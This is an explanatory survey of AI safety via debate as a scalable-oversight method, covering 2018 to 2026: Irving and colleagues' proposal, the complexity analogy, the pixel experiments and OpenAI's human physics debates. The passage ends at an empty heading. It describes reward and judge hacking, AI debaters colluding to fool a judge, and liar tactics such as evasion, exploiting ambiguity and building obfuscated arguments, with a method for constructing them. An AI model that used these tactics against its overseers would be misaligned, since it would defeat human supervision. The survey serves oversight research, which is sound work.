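# AI safety via debate, 2018–2026: from a training proposal to human-judged experiments and back to training

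## Debate as training and debate as an aid to judging

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check directly, a problem known as scalable oversight. Two players argue about an answer in front of a judge, who decides the winner. The players are usually AI models, though people have played the part in some experiments. The judge is either a person or a model, often one weaker than the players. Its premise is that someone who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell who won an argument about it.

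Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two players see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The players then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one player's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

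Later experimenters changed the debate format. In the version most common in recent training work, a proposer gives an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct. Other studies require one player to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one.

### Two uses for a verdict

In debate training, the verdict becomes a reward used to update the debating models. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask a judge model for its verdict eight times on each debate. If six of the eight verdicts go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and the training algorithm adjusts the model accordingly. The full debate is needed only during training. Irving and colleagues had already observed that at test time the debate can stop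 once the players have stated their answers. In a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first response.

In inference-time debate, the judge decides which answer to believe, and no model is updated. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue over questions about a short story that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. Debate used this way makes the judge better informed, but every new question needs its own debate.

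Debate was originally proposed as a training method. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls it "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Much of the experimental literature, however, studies debate at inference time, as an aid to judging. "Multi-agent debate" is an unrelated line of work in which several models discuss a problem and then vote, with the aim of producing better answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes it from debate as oversight because it has no judge to convince.

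### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like those that received high rewards more likely. The algorithm uses only the reward, so anything the designers wanted but didn't include in it has no effect on the result.

In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a model trains against itself or a copy of itself. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way. The training gets harder as the model improves, because its opponent improves too. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a debate needs a judge to pick the winner, and the judge can be wrong.

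Three abbreviations distinguish the sources of reward for language models:

- **RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes the reward from people's judgements of a model's outputs. Because human time is expensive, developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements and let it score most of the outputs. Irving and colleagues expected debate to need the same device, with people judging some debates and a predictor judging the rest.
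- **RLAIF**, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model as the judge. It is fast and applies to almost any task, but Elasky and colleagues note that machine labels suffer from quality problems and break down under adversarial pressure.
- **RLVR**, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key.

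Debate training adds an opponent to RLHF or RLAIF, so the judge sees the answer together with the opponent's best attempt to discredit it. There is little need for debate training when answers can be checked automatically. Researchers still run most of it on mathematics, because they can hide the answer key from the training process and use it afterwards to find out what the model learned.

The main danger in all of these schemes is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned, without doing the task any better. This is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. For example, if a judge favors long or confident answers, training can produce long, confident answers whether or not they are correct. An opponent that points out mistakes in an answer is supposed to reduce the reward for exploiting the judge this way. But the opponent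 is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so it can learn to exploit the judge's errors too.

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer unopposed. Usually the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), describe this as simulating a worst case of RLHF, where human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that the forced lying probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, which debate can beat too easily. In open consultancy, a fairer comparison, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Outside the laboratory, a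 person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Since the two uses have different products, they need different measures. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the judge says about it. One might expect the two to rise and fall together, but they need not, as an invented example shows. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions before debate training and 100 comparable ones after it, with these results:

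| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 | 15 |
| **Proposer accuracy** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **Judge accuracy** | **80%** | **55%** |

The judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so it gives 50 + 30 = 80 correct verdicts before training and 40 + 15 = 55 after. Whether that counts as success depends on what the debate was for. A person who relies on the verdicts is worse off, because the judge now rejects 40 right answers and accepts only 40, down from 50. A developer who discards the judge after training and deploys the proposer alone gets 80 right answers instead of 60.

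A judge this poor can still train a better proposer, because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. After training, the judge accepts half of the right answers (40 of 80) and a quarter of the wrong ones (5 of 20), so a right answer is still twice as likely to be accepted. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) makes the general point that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, much as an imperfect reward model can still improve a model in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example, the gap in acceptance rates was much wider before training, when the judge accepted 83% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the gap closed altogether, the proposer would have nothing left to learn from, and if it reversed, training would push the proposer towards mistakes.

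High judge accuracy, for its part, is no guarantee of a useful reward. A judge that accepted every answer in the right-hand column would score 80%, well above the 55% in the table, and would teach the proposer nothing, because every answer would earn the same. For this reason some recent studies avoid plain accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be written as

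$$\text{MCC} = (r - w)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

where *r* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, *p* the proposer's accuracy, and *q* the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The difference *r* − *w* is the gap that the proposer learns from. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the invented example the coefficient falls from 0.58 to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as their working definition of reward hacking, so by their standard this run has been hacked, even though the proposer came out of it better. They describe a concurrent 2026 experiment with roughly this shape, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

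Elasky and colleagues use a different statistic, macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. They also argue that accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned. This is plausible when the judge rejects right answers occasionally. It is less reassuring when the judge rejects half of them, as in the table, because much of the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is then lost.

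The choice of measure also depends on who chooses the answers. When the experimenter assigns them, proposer accuracy has no meaning, because the debaters don't decide what to claim. Khan and colleagues assigned the answers in their debates, so judge accuracy was the natural measure. Training the debaters does not by itself change this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters but still assigned the answers, and they measured judge accuracy.

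### What an experiment without training can show

An inference-time study of the invented example would have produced only the left-hand column of the table. That column is still useful because it shows whether the judge tends to favour the right answer before training, and therefore whether the first steps of training would reward right answers more than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that training could amplify mistakes the model already makes. If the debaters can choose their own positions, the study can also test for this by counting how often the model persuades the judge when its own answer is wrong.

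Inference-only experiments cannot show what the players will learn once they are rewarded for winning. The same 2024 paper calls their results a proxy that provides no direct evidence about debate as a training protocol. It notes that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training has converged. Models not trained to win may miss flaws that a practised critic would find, but they may also fail to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They conclude that it is best to train models for debate first, even for using debate as a check on a deployed system.

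Best-of-N sampling falls between the two kinds of study. The experimenter draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, which imitates the effect of a reward without changing the model's parameters. Arcadia Alignment applied this to both players, selecting the critiques that most lowered each answer's score and then the answers that scored best despite them. Even with ten samples, the proposer's win rate sometimes rose while its accuracy fell, which is a small-scale form of judge hacking. But because the method treats each question separately, it cannot show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that such tricks generalize more easily than mathematical skill does.

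Arcadia Alignment calls success at inference time "necessary but not sufficient" for success in reinforcement learning. It is hard to dispute that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is less certain, because a critic that is useless at first might become useful with training. Kenton and colleagues report that the main benefit of debate in their experiments emerged during training.

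### The periods in outline

- **2018.** Irving and colleagues proposed debate training. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were then too weak to try it on, so the paper relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images of digits.
- **2019–2020.** Researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people, and in 2020 they described the problem of obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate.
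- **2021–2023.** A group at New York University tested whether debates help human readers answer questions about texts they have not read in full. The group trained no debaters, and judge accuracy was the measure.
- **2023–2024.** Language models took over as debaters and often as judges. Most of this work was inference-time debate, with a few small training experiments such as that of Arnesen and colleagues.
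- **2023–2026.** Theorists returned to the question of what trained debaters would do, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which treats debate as a zero-sum game and uses the players' expected payoffs to justify training by self-play.
- **2025–2026.** The UK AI Security Institute built a research programme around debate training. Inference-time studies continued beside it, among them *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which compared human judges with model judges.
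- **2026.** Several groups trained language models on debates with reinforcement learning and measured what happened to the proposer.

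## The 2018 proposal to train models by self-play

Human feedback can train a model only on tasks where people can recognize a good result. Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the model learns by imitation. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize success. The answers to still harder tasks may contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. Developers could train a second model to point out the flaws, but the person may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The criticism must then be criticized in turn, and so on. Debate is the natural end of this regress. Two players keep attacking each other's statements until they reach one that the person can judge.

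In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained how he arrived at the idea. He had been thinking about amplification, Christiano's scheme in which a person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions and a model answers those. One could train a module to explain the model's answers, then another to explain the explanations, but this struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". After DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came out, he realized that if each module looked for flaws in the previous module's output, the stack would become a zero-sum game, and machine learning had just turned out to be very good at those.

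### The comparison with Go

Irving and colleagues regarded AlphaZero as a working case of debate, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. A novice cannot tell whether a move chosen by AlphaZero is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers with a countermove and the two copies play on until the game ends, the novice can count the score.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed training debaters by self-play, which keeps them equally strong. If one debater were much stronger, it might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

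In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that developers could train the debaters against the model that predicts people's verdicts, using ordinary reinforcement learning or a tree search like AlphaGo's. After training, a user who wanted more assurance than the opening answer gave could run a thousand simulated debates to see which answer tends to win. Users who cared about the reasons could judge a few debates themselves, which is inference-time debate. Irving therefore had both training and inference in mind early on, but he assumed that debaters used at inference time would already be trained to win.

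### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska, but a person cannot tell from that answer alone whether somewhere else would be better. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could stop there. Bob would win by naming a better destination whenever one existed, so Alice could win only by opening with the best one.

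But the judge may be missing a fact. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one player resigns because they see no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The debate should not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after hearing "Bali" and again after hearing about the passport.

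Each statement rebuts the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the players never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice abandoned Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original suggestion. One path can represent the whole tree only if strong players chose it, because a strong player who could have won by a different path would have taken it.

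One demonstrated flaw therefore defeats an argument, however many other points the player has made. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find their rule unnatural. A judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after learning that the same player's other point was misleading.

The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the paper's central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting.

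### From checking an answer to judging a debate

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to estimate how much a debate could add to a limited judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The players may have unlimited computing power.

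Suppose first that *H* sees only the question *q*. It can then decide the problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time.

Now one player, Alice, supplies a statement *x* for *H* to check. The correct answer is "yes" if *H* would accept some *x*. This is the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid can take a very long search, but checking a completed grid is quick. Ordinary human feedback corresponds to this level because the person has to check a finished answer alone.

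If Bob then replies to *x* with a statement *y*, aiming to make *H* say no, Alice can force a win exactly when there exists an *x* such that *H* accepts for all *y*. If no such *x* exists, Bob can refute whatever she plays. Chess players similarly look for a move that is good against every reply. Each further move by Alice adds another "there exists" (∃), and each further move by Bob adds another "for all" (∀).

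| Statements | Condition for a "yes" | Class | Training method in the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. A textbook theorem shows that any such problem can take the form in the last row, with a suitable *H*. In the debate, Alice chooses the values that follow "there exists" and Bob chooses those that follow "for all". *H* then checks their one sequence of moves. With optimal play, Alice wins if and only if the true answer is "yes". Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is larger than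 NP, but nobody has proved it.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take it far too long to work out. Take a small invented case, in which Alice claims that there are seven primes among the numbers from 0 to 15. There are really six. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are two. The judge checks only that four and three make seven.
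2. Bob points to the upper half as the lie. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob points to the range from 12 to 15, which contains only 13. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15.
4. Bob points to 14–15. Alice has to name one of the two as prime and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can always challenge a false count. If her total is right, she can give true counts at every split, and Bob cannot win. Sixteen numbers took four splits, and 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take only a hundred.

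### What the argument assumes

Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded that the judge's limits need not limit the whole system. They also acknowledged that their theory assumes a limited judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. The prime example depends on both assumptions. A judge who sometimes added wrongly could declare a liar the winner, and an honest Alice has to know the true count for every range, which takes an enormous amount of computation when the numbers are large. From 2023 on, theorists returned to the question of how much computation honest play requires.

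The other large assumption is that both players play optimally. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving gave the example of a player who claims that there are no black swans. If exactly one exists, the opponent has to find it, and an opponent too weak to do so will lose to a false claim. OpenAI's later debates between people ran into a related difficulty, obfuscated arguments.

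Even if honesty is the best strategy, training has to find it. Irving and colleagues hoped that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, would bring the players close to an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and keep them there. They knew of no theory that guaranteed this. In one failure they described, both players could become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then be beaten by a player that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. They also hoped that players near the equilibrium would miss some arguments but never deliberately mislead, though they admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

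Their other doubts were about the human judge. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a player might open with a popular falsehood without being penalized. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly. They expected well-trained players to learn to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise.

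Irving and colleagues also conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They kept the game zero-sum so that each player would always gain by exposing the other. Rewarding both players when both are honest would require a better definition of honesty than anyone has, and players who can win together may agree on a consistent set of lies.

### The experiment with digits

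The paper's only machine learning experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

The experimenters assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, and both saw the whole image. In the main version, the honest debater declared the true digit and the liar declared a false one of its choice. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to four or six in total. The judge saw only the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit it scored higher won. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that made a 5 look like an 8.

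Monte Carlo tree search, a search algorithm, chose the pixels for both debaters. Before each move it tried 10,000 continuations, consulting the judge at the end of each, and then played the move it had explored most often. No language model took part, and the judge was the only trained network in the game, so the paper proposed debate training without carrying it out. The experiment tested the central claim's prediction that honesty wins when both players search hard for the best moves.

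| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The debate rows show the share of images on which the honest player won, averaged over both move orders. Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of the time moving second and 87.4% moving first.

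The middle row is the closest match to the baseline because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. Between those two rows, replacing random pixels with ones the players chose raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit. In the last row, the experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded, so a judge guessing between two digits would not reach 50% accuracy. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept an honest player from showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

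Random pixels are a weak baseline. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new version of the experiment that adds consultancy. The players show the judge 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the proposer chooses which label to defend. With a judge trained once on random cells and then left unchanged, the fully optimized proposer chose the correct label 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy across six sets of images. But averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible selection of cells worked about as well, with debate's results ranging from 4 points below this method's to 1.8 points above.

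In a second set of trials, the judges learned from the selections the players actually made, and debate's advantage disappeared. When these judges could also see the claimed label, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST and the best form of debate 94.1%. The post's interpretation is that the opponent mostly kept the proposer away from the judge's blind spots, which is useful but is not the mechanism of the PSPACE argument. The trials used toy images with no reasoning in words, so they do not settle what debate can do elsewhere. The result weakens the 2018 figures as evidence for the complexity analogy, but they remain reasonable evidence that the honest side has the advantage in this game when the judge is fixed.

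### Plans for debates between people

Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether humans could judge debates well, and they could begin testing this without AI debaters. They proposed debates in which people served as both the debaters and the judge. Ideally the debaters would be more capable than the judge, but that was hard to arrange, so the debaters would instead have information the judge lacked. Researchers later used this substitution in many debate experiments.

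"AI safety via debate" describes a prototype game about a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the two debaters can see. The debaters may say anything to the judge and draw rectangles to show where they mean, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal a pixel there and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth.

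In the proposal's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle in a picture is centred on a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

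OpenAI put the game on a public website in May 2018 and released the code, *Single pixel debate game*, under an open licence. Staff had played it informally, and Irving and colleagues reported in the announcement that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie takes effort to construct. They published no win rates and left formal tests to future work.

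Irving and colleagues planned further experiments that were closer to the questions they cared about. One would replace the photograph with a Wikipedia page from which each debater could reveal a single word. Another would have experts debate before a judge with less time, information or expertise. They also wanted to test moral questions on which people's unaided answers are known to be biased, and to see whether a second or third statement reduced the bias. In all of these, the experimenter would assign the sides at random, because both debaters might otherwise choose to tell the truth. The experimenter could also ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statement still reversed that opinion, the debate had not run long enough.

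### Why language had to wait

The eventual goal was debate in ordinary language, which Irving and colleagues wanted to test "as soon as possible". In 2018 they judged that open-ended dialogue models were still far from human performance and difficult to evaluate, and their announcement gave this as the reason for using images. Debate training needed a model that could find the weak point in an argument and explain it to a person, and a second model that could read the exchange and predict the person's verdict. Irving also worried that predicting verdicts might take human-level judgement, in which case developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could train a debater.

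Ten months later, in the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that OpenAI's language work had reached only what he called zero-step or one-step debate, in which a model answers a question and a person judges the answer. In the next stage, the same model would also write a single counterargument and be rewarded for showing that its own answer was wrong. He did not yet know whether standard language models could do this without an added search like AlphaGo's. Until they could, he expected to have to try the game with people in every role.

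## Debates between people at OpenAI, 2019–2020

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued for using people as debaters until language models were capable enough to replace them. They argued that much of what could go wrong with debate involved the human judge. They compared using human debaters to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system that nobody has built yet, except that their participants would know the debaters were human.

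Most safety experiments at the time used video games, robotics or small grid worlds. Irving and Askell thought the weaknesses of human judges might show up only in realistic discussions, especially of questions about values. They also expected findings about judges to outlast any particular training method, because people would not change even if the algorithms did.

### Questions about judges

The 2018 proposal had left open whether debate would reduce a judge's biases or strengthen them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

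In their paper, Irving and Askell asked seven questions about judges. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether experimenters can identify good judges (ideally without an answer key), whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can learn it. They also asked which kinds of question people judge well, which styles of debate they judge well, and whether groups judge better than individuals. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already studied forecasters in a similar way. He found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" by similar methods.

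Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to establish whether the winning strategy, for a given task and judge, is honest. Judge accuracy alone cannot show this. Honest debaters may win because their opponents lie badly, from lack of practice or from distaste, and a trained model might have neither problem. They therefore suggested that debaters practise against each other and that experimenters keep the ones who win most. They still thought of debate as a training method, and practice between people stood in for self-play. They worried most that an experiment would make debate look safe when it was not.

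The task also needed a right answer that the experimenters knew and the judge did not, and a false answer that sounded plausible. The judge needed a few facts to check, but the full argument had to be too long to fit in the debate, or there would be no need for an exchange. The debaters' manner should not reveal who was lying, so Irving and Askell suggested showing judges finished transcripts.

Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates on theoretical computer science among people at OpenAI. In one, a lay judge misunderstood the question, which was whether two classes of problems are probably equal, and believed the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a well-known hard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar described a fast algorithm,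 and the honest debater pressed for exact numbers until the liar's answers implied probabilities that did not add up to one. Every judge picked the honest debater, including those who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell did not present these debates as data, but the experience convinced them that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. In OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists*, they wrote that they were starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

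### The physics debates

A team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving led the work, and hired contractors to debate as well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the aim with an analogy in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). A physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. If researchers could find a rule that rewarded honest answers, they might use a similar rule to reward a model that knows more than its supervisors.

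At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. These were their accuracy with no help and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to what later researchers called consultancy.

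The team gave up this plan. The workers hurried, but debates also failed with very smart, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Barnes and colleagues then set a much higher bar. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They reasoned that any systematic advantage for honesty should be obvious without statistics, and that they could test new rules faster this way. The drawback is that neither of the project's two reports gives an overall accuracy figure, so nobody can say how far short of 90% the debates fell.

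The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts and little calculation. One example is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that weight of water. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They preferred physics because the judge had to follow unfamiliar concepts, and they thought debate would eventually have to work in such cases.

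One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a wrong one. The judge was told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a single proven lie should lose the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought this might cause a problem in training, because if both players start out dishonest, a judge who can only recognize complete honesty gives neither of them a reason to become slightly less dishonest.

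### How the liars won, and the rules against them

In free-text debates, the liar's best tactic was evasion. When faced with an awkward question about ice of varying density, one liar pretended not to understand it and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote a few short claims and objected to their opponent's. They then picked one disputed objection, and the next round covered only that. The winner of the last round won the whole debate.

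This stopped liars from changing the subject, but arguments were limited to 250 characters, so liars could still exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one liar claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement increases, but the water need not spill. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the liar chose the meaning that made that step true.

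The remedy was cross-examination. Suppose the software saves a copy of each debater whenever that debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater can ask the copy several times. If the answers are consistent, the honest debater challenges the step that this meaning makes false. If they vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

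Barnes told Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, that the idea arose from a problem with an earlier plan. She had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because the opponent could take the debate in so many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later.

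Experimenters cannot copy people, so the team tried to approximate the effect of copying a debater. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two could return to the original statement, agree on what it meant and replay the debate from there. A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could also answer instead.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Each step of the check may involve more data than the judge could read. A debater can only summarize it, and summaries are ambiguous. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask about any bit of the data and get the answer the debater would have given at the start. But Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, because a debater's copies have to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable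 to an opponent who is also a copy. That could make training unstable.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (December 2020), list further rules that the project had adopted by then:

| How a dishonest debater could win | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making claims that are each true but mislead when put together | The opponent may make the next round about which answer the claims support |
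| Exploiting doubt about whether a vague statement counts as "true" | The judge decides only which of two answers is better |
| Returning to the same point so that the debate never ends | Debaters pay a little of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstating a probability | Debaters earn points according to how accurate their probabilities are |

The last rule is needed because rewarding wins alone would teach debaters to exaggerate. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar looks better than the honest debater, who says 98%, in 98 cases out of 100.

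The payment works because an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can pay to steer the debate there, win, and recover the payment, while a liar who pays to search for a flaw in a sound argument never recovers it. Splitting the debate into rounds and cross-examining the opponent also help only an honest debater who can recognize the false step.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes encountered the difficulty in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She argued for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster). As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument failed because its conclusion would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, but she could not identify the false step.

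An obfuscated argument is long and contains few flaws, perhaps only one. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false. The judge has time to check only one step. An honest debater who knows which step is false can point to it and win. One who doesn't know has to pick a step at random, with a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater's argument stands.

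In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, seven splits are enough to isolate one false count among 100, because the honest player knows at each split which half is wrong. A player who has to guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being right all seven times. Barnes and colleagues had worked out how a liar can force the honest player to guess when players can count exactly over short ranges but have to estimate over long ones. The liar claims a total slightly above the truth and, at each split, divides the excess so that both halves look equally plausible. By the time a range is short enough to count, the liar's figure for it is probably correct.

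These arguments are easy to build, and the liar doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, "A implies F" is false exactly when A is true, so exactly one of the two claims is false. With a small change in wording, the liar can split each claim again in the same way without adding a second falsehood. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so seven rounds turn F into 128 claims, one of them false.

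### Why not ban them?

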